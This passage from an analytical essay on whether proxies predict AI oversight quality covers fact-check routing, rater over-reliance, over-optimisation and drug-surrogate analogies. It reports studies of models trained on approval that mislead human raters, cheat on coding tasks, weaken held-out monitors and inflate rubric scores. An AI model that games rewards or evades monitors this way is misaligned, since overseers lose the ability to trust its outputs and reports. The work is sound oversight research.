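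When confidence was above 0.62, the researchers kept the AI's verdict. For the other 280 sentences they used the majority verdict of several human raters. The AI was right on about 92.4% of the 1,638 sentences that it kept, and the human majority was right on 71.3% of the rest. Accuracy on the whole set was therefore

(1,638 × 0.924 + 280 × 0.713) ÷ 1,918 = 0.893, or 89.3%,

compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. Routing helped because the AI's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy, and because people's accuracy fell less than the AI's on the sentences where the AI was unsure. The researchers chose the cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured the result, which probably makes the gain look slightly larger than it would be on new ones.

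The gain was much smaller in a follow-up study with a wider range of tasks. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, combined the verdicts of non-experts and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on eight sets of questions. Routing raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, about four more correct answers out of 952. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. In three of the sets, the task was to judge whether an AI assistant had behaved suspiciously in a transcript. On these, the AI's confidence had an AUC of about 0.5, so it was no better than chance for choosing which verdicts to hand to a person.

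### Nine displays of the same fact-check

Jain and colleagues tested nine versions of the assistant, each with a separate group of about 72 raters, while a tenth group worked without help. The versions showed different combinations of search results, selected evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence, and one presented two opposing fact-checks as a short debate.

The table gives results for the 280 low-confidence sentences. The 45% is an estimate calculated from the other figures.

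| What raters saw | Accuracy, AI right | Accuracy, AI wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The paper gives overall accuracy without help as both 67.3% and 69.3%, but only the lower figure fits the split results.)

Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts were the most accurate when the AI was right, but they over-relied on it when it was wrong. Also showing them the AI's confidence did not prevent over-reliance. Search results and evidence together helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. One reason may be that the AI can find good evidence and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Search results alone and the debate made no significant difference, whether the AI was right or wrong.

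In a separate test, the researchers paid raters a bonus for accuracy. This raised unaided accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong from 61.4% to 67.1%. But raters who saw reasoning and verdicts still did much worse on those sentences than unaided raters who could earn the same bonus.

The harm from showing reasoning and verdicts is better established than the overall benefit of showing evidence. The p-value was below 0.001 for the harm and 0.023 for the benefit, which was the only significant improvement among nine comparisons. If none of the displays had an effect and the tests were independent, there would be about a 19% chance of at least one result that strong. With the bonus, the benefit of evidence was no longer significant (72.4% against 68.9%).

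Xu and colleagues tested a display of the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, on questions where the AI was unsure. The display raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the AI was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller rise could be due to chance. About two thirds of the gain came from questions the AI had answered correctly. Even with the display, people correctly answered only a quarter of the questions the AI got wrong.

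To measure the effect of evidence on the whole routing system, Jain and colleagues ran that display again with 264 raters, so that each sentence had enough verdicts for a majority vote. The majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. Accuracy on the whole set was 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone, so wrong verdicts fell from about 236 to 167. But the researchers let people from earlier rounds take part again, and acknowledge that practice may explain some of the improvement.

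### Which proxy would have picked the best display

We can treat each of the nine displays as a small trial and ask which one a developer would have chosen using each proxy. Evidence with search results had the highest overall accuracy and was the only display that clearly helped when the AI was right without doing harm when the AI was wrong.

A developer who chose the kind of help that produced the most agreement with the AI would have made the wrong choice. Based on the figures in the table, raters agreed with the AI's verdict about 58% of the time without help, 62% with evidence and 74% with reasoning and verdicts. Choosing by accuracy on the sentences the AI got right would also have favoured reasoning and verdicts. Choosing by time spent would have favoured search results alone, which slowed raters most but did not make them more accurate. A developer who looked only for an absence of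 over-reliance could have chosen the debate, which had the lowest overall accuracy, at 64.9%.

Overall accuracy picks the evidence display here, but only because the AI was often wrong on these sentences. Suppose the AI had been right on 90% of them and raters had responded to its right and wrong verdicts as before. Overall accuracy would have been

- 0.9 × 79.3% + 0.1 × 64.0% = 77.8% with evidence, and
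- 0.9 × 86% + 0.1 × 45% = 81.9% with reasoning and verdicts.

The ranking reverses once the AI is right more than about 74% of the time. A developer who chose by overall accuracy would then pick the display that left raters worst at correcting the AI's mistakes.

The study does not show whether a good display could have been chosen from raters' opinions. After each verdict, raters recorded how confident they were, and those with a display rated how helpful it was. Jain and colleagues did not use the confidence ratings in their analysis and report no results for helpfulness. Average ratings for each condition would let other researchers compare a display's effect on confidence with its effect on accuracy.

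Splitting rater accuracy by whether the AI fact-checker was right also does not give a detection rate for false sentences, because the fact-checker could be wrong either by passing a false sentence or by rejecting a true one. The results therefore cannot show whether a display made raters better at catching false sentences or only more willing to accept true ones.

Even with those figures, nine displays could not establish a trial-level association. They all shared the same AI, task and unaided comparison group. If that group happened to do badly, all nine displays would look better than they were.

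### Raters with more practice

Jain and colleagues later ran another round with raters from the same pool, who by then had more practice. Each of the four conditions had about 470 people. On the 280 low-confidence sentences, unaided raters were right 74.1% of the time, slightly more often than raters with evidence in the earlier round.

Evidence no longer improved accuracy significantly. The fullest display, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence, lowered accuracy to 70.0% (p = 0.004). In the earlier round, that display had made no significant difference to overall accuracy, so a developer might have considered it harmless and kept it. Across all sentences, accuracy with routing was 90.3% with unaided raters, 90.5% with evidence and 88.9% with the fullest display.

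Practice is the most likely reason the raters improved, although those who chose to return may also have been better at the task. Either way, a tool's effect depends on how well raters do without it. A developer who measured the benefit of displaying evidence once and kept relying on that figure would have overestimated how much the display still helped.

### When people and AI beat the better of the two

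Many experiments compare people who have AI help only with people who have none. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) showed why this is not enough in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse by 0.23 than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

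The result depended on which of the two was better. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
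| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro's team suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, people will find it hardest to correct an AI on the tasks where it most exceeds their ability, and those are the tasks oversight tools are meant for. In these experiments, showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average.

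Most of those experiments predate ChatGPT-style assistants, but newer ones show the same pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to collect 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone. Combinations also did better when people and the AI handled different parts of the work. Both findings come from comparing studies that also differed in other ways, and only 171 of the results included how the AI performed alone.

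Comparing raters' accuracy with that of the AI alone shows when they are accurate mainly because they agree with it. A rater who is less accurate than the AI may still be useful, because accuracy counts missed errors and wrongly rejected answers equally. Suppose an AI gets 950 of 1,000 answers right, and a rater catches 80% of the errors but wrongly rejects 5% of the correct answers. The rater corrects 40 answers and wrongly rejects about 48, so accuracy falls from 95% to 94.2%. But if a missed error does ten times as much damage as a wrong rejection, the total damage falls from 500 units to about 148.

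## Why a validated proxy can stop working

The evidence for any proxy, including overall accuracy, comes from past outputs and past raters, but a developer wants to use it on the next model. Transport is the assumption that a relation between a proxy and the true outcome in past cases will also hold in new ones. It can fail for three reasons:

- Developers train a system toward the proxy, which makes high-scoring outputs more common, including those that score well for the wrong reasons.
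- The outputs become harder to judge, for example because a more capable model makes fewer obvious mistakes.
- The raters change, as when practice removed most of the benefit of showing evidence to fact-checkers.

A change in the mix of raters is the easiest change to allow for. Suppose a critic model raises novices' detection rate by 12 percentage points and experts' by 2. If half the raters are novices, the average gain is 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 2 = 7 points. If the developer later hires more experts and only a tenth of raters are novices, the gain falls to 0.1 × 12 + 0.9 × 2 = 3 points. The developer can predict this drop without a new experiment, but only if it has measured the two groups separately and can assume that each still responds to the critic model as before.

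Harder outputs are more difficult to allow for, because the proxy may never have been tested on anything similar. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied rubrics, lists of criteria that an AI judge marks as met or unmet. It measured how often a rubric score favoured the same answer as GPT-4.1, the reference judge. With basic rubrics, the two agreed on 66.2% of pairs of answers from a weak model but only 40.3% of pairs from a stronger one. Neither model had been trained on the rubrics. Ties counted as mistakes, so the rubrics were not necessarily worse than guessing on the stronger model's answers, but they often failed to tell them apart. Rubrics refined by comparing excellent answers did better on these pairs, but still agreed with GPT-4.1 less than half the time.

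### Raters before and after a model's training

Wen and colleagues tested how training a model toward a proxy for human approval affects the people who judge its answers. In one task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long passage. They saw the passage, two possible answers, and the model's choice with its argument. In the other, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program the model wrote, and could write tests and run it. The raters judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing whether the model gave each answer before or after the training.

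For programming problems, code earned the training reward if it passed the two simplest tests. This proxy correlated with raters' verdicts at 0.59, almost as strongly as different raters' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). For reading questions, Wen's team tried two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar answers and the other on general preferences between chatbot replies.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
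|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In all three cases, training hardly made the models' answers more correct. The acceptance rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so differences in question difficulty can't explain the change. With the task-specific reward, the share of wrong answers that raters caught fell from 59% to 35%. Raters made no less effort, since readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

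When Wen's team rewarded correctness itself, the models became more accurate and misled raters far less often. The problem was therefore the mismatch between the reward and correctness, not training as such.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that faults in the training code made this gap unrealistically large. The reward models for the reading task were not given the passage, so they could not determine whether an answer was correct. The model being trained was given so little of the passage that about 87% of the questions were impossible to answer from it, so it could not learn to answer correctly.

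Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, using a newer model (Llama 3.1) and step-by-step reasoning, and gave both the reward model and the model being trained enough of the passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but again hid the passage from the reward model and cut it short for the model being trained, accuracy stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the programming task, the task-specific reward or the human study.

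Wen's team stands by its claim, and replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?* that many companies also have to cut long texts, and that withholding the passage simulates people having no time to check it. The critics accept that training on human approval can reward misleading answers, and say this has already happened with feedback from users. The study is good evidence of what can happen to raters when a reward barely depends on correctness, but weak evidence of how large the effect is in ordinary training.

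Nobody has tested whether the newer model's remaining mistakes are harder to catch. Suppose raters accepted its wrong answers at the same rates as with the task-specific reward, 41.0% before training and 65.1% afterwards. In every hundred answers, the number of wrong answers would fall from 51 to 28, and the number of wrong answers accepted would fall from about 21 to 18. Slightly fewer errors would get through, even though raters would catch a much smaller share of them.

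### How over-optimisation works

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the gap between a proxy and the true score grows as optimisation continues. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of human judges to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on these labels to serve as proxies. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept.

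With both methods, the proxy score kept rising while the large model's score rose, peaked and then fell. This is over-optimisation. For best-of-n sampling, the curve for the true score was

true score = d × (α − β × d),

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones (it is the square root of a quantity called the KL divergence). The constant α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly it wears off, so the score peaks at d = α ÷ 2β. For reinforcement learning, log d replaces the d inside the brackets. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from results with up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted results with up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave better true scores.

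Ordinary random error cannot explain the fall. If the proxy equals the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, each point gained on the proxy brings an average true gain equal to the proxy's reliability (the share of its variance that is not noise). The average true gain is then smaller than the proxy gain, but never negative.

A rare output that the proxy badly overrates can explain the fall. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers. Two have a probability of 49% each and qualities of 0.9 and 0.6. The third has a probability of 2% and a quality of 0.4. The proxy is 0.6 times the quality plus 0.4 times an irrelevant score, which is 1 for the rare answer and 0 for the others. The proxy scores are therefore 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the worst answer gets the highest score. Yet when the answers are weighted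 by their probabilities, the correlation between proxy and quality is 0.82, and the proxy would probably pass a validation study.

| Answers to choose from | Average proxy score | Average true quality | Chance of picking the worst answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.74 | 2% |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.84 | 8% |
| 20 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 33% |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 87% |

Using the proxy to choose among four answers helps, because it usually picks the better of the two common kinds. With 100 answers, the rare kind nearly always appears and gets the highest proxy score, so choosing this way no longer helps.

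Other imperfect proxies behave differently. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so choosing by it does no harm. It also cites work showing that, under optimisation, true quality can improve steadily, decline from the start, or decline and then recover. The outcome depends on whether the proxy's errors favour the outputs that optimisation makes more common.

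### Recent results with AI judges

Newer models show the same rise and fall when AI judges supply the reward. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini grading its answers against rubrics. Every 20 training steps, they had GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the model's answers on a separate benchmark. GPT-4o-mini's scores for the model climbed to 72%, but Claude's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. On science questions, Claude's scores fell by about 22 points from their peak. Stricter grading could explain why Claude's scores were lower, but not why they fell while GPT-4o-mini's rose.

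Yang's team slowed the decline by ignoring a random part of each rubric at every step, so no criterion always earned a reward. When they ignored about half the criteria, the science score still fell by 16 points.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured what share of the criteria that the training judge newly marked as met were unanimously judged unmet by a panel of three stronger models. With a weak training judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

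The rubrics remained flawed even when a stronger judge was used in training. AI judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without it preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers were more complete but less factually correct, relevant and concise. Similarly, a developer who trained a critic model on comprehensiveness could get critiques that cover more points but are less often right.

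In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained on legal reasoning earned higher proxy rewards while its accuracy on 320 test examples fell by 43 percentage points. Its answers had more citations and legal jargon and were 86 words longer on average. *Optimizing the Score* describes a case closer to error detection. After a prompt was revised, the score for how well a model's reasons matched the expected ones rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. But the model had copied the expected wording, and the defects it reported were no more likely to be real than before.

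Validation can even favour the wrong proxy. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites work on reward models that reason before scoring. These models consistently beat simpler ones on validation tasks, but their lead shrank and often reversed once researchers trained other models against them. The survey also reports that retraining a reward model on fresh human feedback slows over-optimisation, although each round helps less than the one before.

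### Measures kept out of training

One precaution is to train on one measure and hold out another to check the result. In preliminary experiments in 2026, researchers tested whether the held-out measure stays reliable. They trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems that it could pass by cheating. The reward fell when one chosen monitor flagged the work as suspicious, while several others scored the same work without affecting the reward. Some monitors were language models that read the work, and others were probes.

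Monitors not used in training sometimes became worse at telling cheating from honest work. Training against a probe weakened the language-model monitors, and training against a weak language model weakened the probes. Training against the strongest language model tended to improve the other monitors, and the trained model rarely evaded the one it was trained against. In one run against a weak monitor, the AUC of a strong monitor not used in training fell from 0.996 to 0.810. The strong monitor still rated cheating as suspicious, but it had begun to rate honest programs as suspicious too, so a developer who tracked only its detection rate would have missed the problem.

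In other runs, cheating looked less suspicious to a monitor but still more suspicious than honest work. A developer could correct for this by choosing a new cut-off. These results come from one small model in one setting, with wide margins of error, and the researchers could not predict which pairs of measures would fail together. Still, the results show that a measure can stop being valid even when it is left out of the reward.

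### Errors that many proxies share

Using more proxies helps only if they fail in different cases. Suppose each of ten tests has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous fault. If the misses are independent, the chance that all ten tests miss it is 0.2 to the power of ten, or about one in ten million. But if there is a 5% chance that a shared flaw causes all ten tests to miss the fault, the chance that they all miss it is at least one in twenty, even though each test's miss rate is still 20%.

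*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, applies this argument to AI agents that do safety research. Researchers cannot safely give a powerful AI the chance to cause serious harm and see whether it does, so they rely on proxies such as honesty tests and probes, and combine the results into an overall safety assessment. The paper argues that this assessment could be badly overconfident even if the agents are not trying to deceive anyone. Training on human approval leaves mostly the errors that reviewers are least likely to notice, and agents with the same weights and training data tend to make the same errors.

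One commenter on *Automated alignment is harder than you think* replied that people will know AI research is unreliable and give it less weight, so the main harm would be a great deal of weak evidence, with less false confidence than the paper predicts. Another argued that part of the problem is easier to check than the paper suggests, because engineers can measure whether tests covered the situations that matter, but accepted that wider coverage does not show whether a proxy is relevant or solve the problem of shared errors. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* is more optimistic about experimental work, which it compares to normal science, where people have a good record of judging results.

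Giving AI research less weight protects people from overconfidence only if they discount it enough, and they don't know how large a shared error is. Later experiments correct many errors in normal science, but the paper warns that a developer might deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. The paper doesn't measure how common such errors are. Its argument also applies, on a smaller scale, to critic models. Fluent writing could raise comprehensiveness scores, preference and confidence together, so a developer should not count those increases as three separate signs of better error detection.

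### Choosing drugs by a marker

An AI model in training changes in response to its scores, whereas a drug does not adapt to the marker that doctors use to judge it. Torcetrapib, for example, remained the same molecule throughout its trial, whatever the blood tests showed. Bacteria that evolve resistance to an antibiotic are a closer parallel to AI models, because they also change in response to efforts to control them.

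Drug developers do choose drugs by markers, however, and selection alone can cause over-optimisation. None of the three answers in the worked example changed, and Gao and colleagues found the same fall with best-of-n sampling, which doesn't change the model. A company that screened 100 compounds and kept the one that moved a marker most would be more likely to pick one with an unusual, harmful effect than a company that screened four.

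The pressure on a proxy is usually weaker in medicine than in AI training. Companies can test only a few drugs in people, they look at safety as well as the marker, and a trial that counts deaths can reveal a bad choice. Training may involve hundreds of steps or more, each starting from the result of the last, so the model can end up producing outputs that were almost absent from the data used to validate the proxy.

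How much this weakens the analogy depends on what the developer does with the proxy. Comparing a few finished critic models by specificity, without training any of them on it, is much like choosing between drugs, and the medical methods apply reasonably well. Training a critic on the proxy, as OpenAI did with contractors' preferences, is more likely than most drug trials to weaken the relation between the proxy and real error detection. The same is true of training a model on the verdicts of raters who use the critic.

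The surrogate threshold effect needs the most care in these cases, because using it means counting a larger gain in the proxy as safer. In the three-answer example, a straight line through the results for one and four answers predicts a true quality of 0.95 when the proxy reaches 0.63. The actual quality is 0.47, and a developer who had stopped measuring outcomes after release would not see the difference. A developer who trains toward a proxy therefore needs a maximum gain as well as a minimum, and the maximum should be no higher than the largest gain at which someone has measured the true outcome.

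## How to test a proxy for oversight quality

Researchers need results from many oversight tools to learn whether a proxy predicts which ones help, but experiments with raters have seldom compared more than a handful. A study could fill this gap in seven steps. The proposed design combines the medical methods with Schultzberg's work on product changes, and it is not an established protocol. Suppose a developer wants to know whether critic models that write more specific critiques help raters catch more faults in code.

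1. Define the true outcome and the class of tools before collecting data. The outcome could be the share of faulty programs that raters reject for the right reason within ten minutes, together with the share of sound programs they wrongly reject. The class could be critic models that comment on a program before the rater's verdict, which would exclude search aids.
2. Collect many critic models, including some that seem poor, and randomly assign each rater to work with one of them or unaided. If every model already writes good critiques, the gains in specificity may be too similar to show a relation.
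3. Give raters a random mix of programs with natural faults, planted faults and no faults, and report the three sets of results separately.
4. Score specificity on one set of programs and collect raters' verdicts on another, so that an easy batch of programs cannot raise both.
5. Plot each critic model as a point and estimate the trial-level relation, correcting for noise. Do this for the detection rate and again for the false alarm rate.
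6. Choose an acceptable risk of adopting a model that doesn't help, and calculate the gain in specificity needed to stay within it. Set a maximum gain too, no higher than the largest gain in the study.
7. After adopting models on the basis of specificity alone, keep testing a random share of them with raters.

### Choosing comparisons and programs

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses experiments on how much AI helps people do harm. It recommends testing people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. In the code example, each critic model would accept or reject the programs itself in the AI-alone condition. This would show whether raters add anything to the model's verdicts.

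Vaccaro's team also warn against treating "no significant difference" as evidence of safety. A developer who claims a critic model doesn't cause more false alarms should set a limit in advance, such as an increase of two percentage points, and show that the whole confidence interval for the increase lies below it.

The choice of programs matters because faults that somebody has already reported are probably easier to notice than unreported ones. *proxymate* (Darmon, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem at Meta, which wanted to estimate how many accounts on a messaging platform were scams. Experts had labelled about 42,000 accounts, but mostly ones that had already attracted suspicion. Scams made up 31.9% of this sample, but only an estimated 3.0% after the researchers weighted it to resemble the whole platform. One cheaper measure had agreed well with the experts on the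 original sample. After weighting, the three candidate measures detected only 17% to 32% of the scams, and Meta rejected them all.

Weighting could not fully solve the problem, because a few unsuspicious accounts had to represent many others. A developer should therefore pick some programs at random from ordinary work and pay experts to examine them thoroughly, even though most will be sound.

### How many tools the study needs

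Suppose the gains in specificity and detection have a correlation of 0.8 across the critic models. To find a 95% interval for this correlation r from n models, a statistician converts it to

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)),

adds and subtracts 1.96 ÷ √(n − 3), and converts the two results back. For r = 0.8, z is 1.10. With 10 models the margin is 0.74, so z runs from 0.36 to 1.84 and the correlation from 0.34 to 0.95.

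| Critic models | 95% interval for the correlation | Equivalent range of R² |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 to 0.95 | 0.12 to 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.55 to 0.92 | 0.31 to 0.84 |
| 50 | 0.67 to 0.88 | 0.45 to 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.72 to 0.86 | 0.51 to 0.74 |

With 10 models, specificity might account for anywhere from an eighth to nearly all of the variation in detection gains. Considerable uncertainty remains even with 50 models, and the real intervals would be wider because the calculation ignores errors in measuring each model's effects. The German institute IQWiG's standard is that the lower limit of the correlation's confidence interval must be above 0.85. A study that found a correlation of 0.9 would need 86 models to meet it.

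Darmon and colleagues give rules of thumb for the number of past experiments. They consider the relation unreliable with fewer than five experiments and say its estimated slope is typically stable with about ten or more. With fewer than about 30, they recommend calculating intervals by repeatedly resampling the experiments, because the usual formula makes the intervals too narrow.

A proxy may predict the direction of an effect better than its size. Meta wanted to predict how a change would affect revenue after unpaid bills, which takes at least 60 days to measure. Darmon's team compared an immediate prediction with the final result for 27 changes in 22 experiments. They altered the published figures to protect confidential data, but say the overall pattern is unchanged. The R² was 0.82, and the prediction and the final result had the same sign in 23 cases. But when the team predicted each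 result from the other 26, the average error was about twice the typical standard error of a single result. They approved the proxy for deciding whether a change helped, but not for estimating by how much.

The critic models can share one group of unaided raters. Subtracting the same unaided detection rate from each model's result shifts all the results equally, so it doesn't affect the correlation. However, an error in that rate would make every model look better or worse than it is, so the unaided group should be large. Suppose raters do 100 reviews of faulty programs and 100 of sound ones with each of 50 models, and unaided raters do 1,000 of each. The total is 12,000 reviews, or 2,000 hours at ten minutes each.

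The reviews for each model should come from many raters. If only five people tested a model, their skill would strongly affect its result, and a formula that treated every review as independent would understate the standard error. In one of Schultzberg's simulations, standard errors that were 20% too small made a true R² of 0.60 appear as 0.34, which could lead a developer to reject a good proxy.

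### Applying the threshold

The gain needed to adopt a new critic model depends on how precisely the developer measures its specificity. In Schultzberg's customer support example, halving the standard error of the measured gain lowered the required gain from 2.94 points to 2.36, and doubling it raised the required gain to 5.18. Scoring more critiques is cheap, so a developer should do that before paying for more raters.

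Revising a critic model until it barely passes makes the rule riskier. In Schultzberg's example, which used a 10% limit, an average of 4.9% of the released changes failed to help, because most gains were well above the threshold. A change exactly at the threshold had the full 10% risk of not helping. A team that stops improving each model as soon as it passes will mostly release models near the threshold, where the risk is close to 10%.

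Some groups of tools may also not follow the overall relation. Schultzberg simulated records in which one change in five came from a second group, where the proxy was a poor guide to the outcome. The estimated R² for the mixture was 0.34, close to the true value of 0.33, but 26% of the released changes failed to improve the outcome, despite the 10% limit. A developer should therefore check what critic models far from the line have in common. If the developer can identify a subgroup, such as models that run the code, a statistical test can show whether its slope differs. Random audits are the main protection against subgroups that nobody has identified.

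### Combining several proxies

No single proxy is likely to capture everything a critic model does for a rater. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several short-term outcomes into one prediction of a long-term outcome. They use two sets of data. An experiment records who received the treatment and their short-term outcomes, while a separate set records the short-term and long-term outcomes of other people. From the second set, researchers estimate

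surrogate index = E(Y | S, X),

the average long-term outcome Y among people with the same short-term outcomes S and the same background characteristics X. They then calculate the index for everyone in the experiment and compare the treated and untreated groups.

Suppose earlier reviews show that the chance of catching a fault is 10 percentage points higher when a critique is specific, and 40 points higher when it includes a failed test. With a linear index, the predicted gain in detection is

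0.10 × gain in specific critiques + 0.40 × gain in critiques with a failed test.

Critic A raises the two shares by 40 and 20 points, so its predicted gain is 4 + 8 = 12 points. Critic B raises them by 60 and 0 points, so its predicted gain is 6 points. A developer using specificity alone would choose B, although A scores higher on the index.

The method requires three assumptions. First, treatment must be effectively random among people with the same background characteristics, which a randomised experiment guarantees. Second, the short-term outcomes must together satisfy Prentice's condition, so the treatment can affect the long-term outcome only through them. Third, people with the same short-term outcomes and background must have the same distribution of long-term outcomes in both datasets, which Athey and colleagues call comparability. Comparability would fail if the earlier reviews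 came from experts and the new raters were novices, unless the index took skill into account.

Athey's team tested the method on a job-training experiment in California with nine years of results from four locations. They pretended not to know the long-term outcomes in Riverside or who had received training in the other three locations. An index based on the first six quarters gave estimates close to the actual long-term effect in Riverside. For employment, its standard error was 35% smaller than that of the estimate based on all nine years of outcomes. The team proposes a library of indices that have worked in several studies, since one success doesn't show that the same index will work for the next programme.

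Nobody can test Prentice's condition when the treatment and the long-term outcome are in separate datasets. Athey and colleagues could test it only because they still had the results they had set aside. Oversight experiments with known faults can record the tool, the proxies and the verdict in the same dataset, so a developer has little reason to leave the condition untested.

Margueritte and colleagues developed a related method for clinical trials, which uses a composite endpoint made only from measurements taken after treatment begins. Unlike a surrogate index, the composite excludes characteristics that treatment cannot change, such as age, because trial endpoints generally may not include them. Researchers fix its formula before the trial. In one set of simulations with an average true effect of 5.67, the best composite was off by 0.40 on average, compared with 2.35 for a linear method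 that used a single marker.

The advantage of combining markers was less clear in real data. Margueritte's team used measurements of premature infants up to the age of two to predict a programme's 6.47-point effect on IQ at age three. Ten methods gave estimates between 4.7 and 7.8 points. The average error was 1.35 points for the best composite, 1.78 for the better of two single-marker methods, and 2.32 for a linear surrogate index. The intervals overlapped widely, so a combination may not beat its best component.

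Combining proxies helps most when each measures a different way the tool works. It can't help with an effect that none of them measures, such as raters no longer looking for faults themselves.

A shared source of error also limits how much combining proxies can help. Suppose an AI grader gives each critique five scores. Each score is the sum of the critique's true quality, the grader's bias toward polished prose and an error unique to that score. These three parts are independent, and each has a variance of 1, so true quality accounts for a third of the variance in one score. Averaging all five scores reduces the variance from the unique errors to 0.2, but the variance from the bias stays at 1, so true quality accounts for 1 ÷ 2.2, or 45%. Adding more such scores can never raise this share above half. A measure from a different source, such as whether a test fails when someone runs the program,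 would help more than a sixth score.

*Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (2026) applies a rule from psychological testing to scores for how AI agents carry out their work: a new measure is worth adding only if it improves prediction over the existing measures. A developer could test a new proxy this way by fitting the index to some critic models with and without it, then comparing how well each version predicts results for the remaining models.

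### Using a marker before anyone has validated it

Doctors and patients sometimes cannot wait until a marker has been validated. Since 1992 the FDA has granted accelerated approval to drugs for serious conditions if they improve a marker that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if the trial fails or the company doesn't complete it.

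This pathway has brought some valuable drugs to patients early. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* names pembrolizumab as a drug that transformed treatment for melanoma and lung cancer. In *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) studied 90 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs between 2012 and 2020. They estimate that early access gave Medicare patients about 76,000 extra years of life by 2022, but three approvals accounted for 68% of that gain.

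About 179,000 Medicare patients received the drugs early. About 80% took a drug for a use that the FDA later fully approved, and 17% for a use that was later withdrawn. Only 45% took a drug for a use with a demonstrated survival benefit. A drug can get full approval without evidence that it lengthens life because the confirmatory trial may also measure a surrogate, which Naci and colleagues say happened in more than half of accelerated approvals. A drug can help patients without lengthening their lives, but a second surrogate doesn't establish that benefit either.

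Withdrawing approval for a cancer drug is slow. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* counts 31 cancer uses withdrawn in the US by August 2025. For the 23 whose approval relied on trials without a comparison group, withdrawal took five years on average. Among 67 drugs still awaiting confirmation, 18 had passed their deadline. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that, among 102 uses that eventually won full approval, the most beneficial drugs tended to finish their confirmatory trials soonest, so a long delay is a warning sign.

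An unconfirmed marker can also become a precedent. The Federation of American Scientists describes how the FDA approved eteplirsen, a drug for a muscle-wasting disease, in 2016 because it slightly raised levels of a muscle protein. The agency then approved three similar drugs on the same marker before any completed study had confirmed a benefit. The Federation wants the FDA to publish the strength of evidence for each marker, review it every year and stop accepting markers that fail. An AI developer could keep a similar record for proxies such as specificity and preference.

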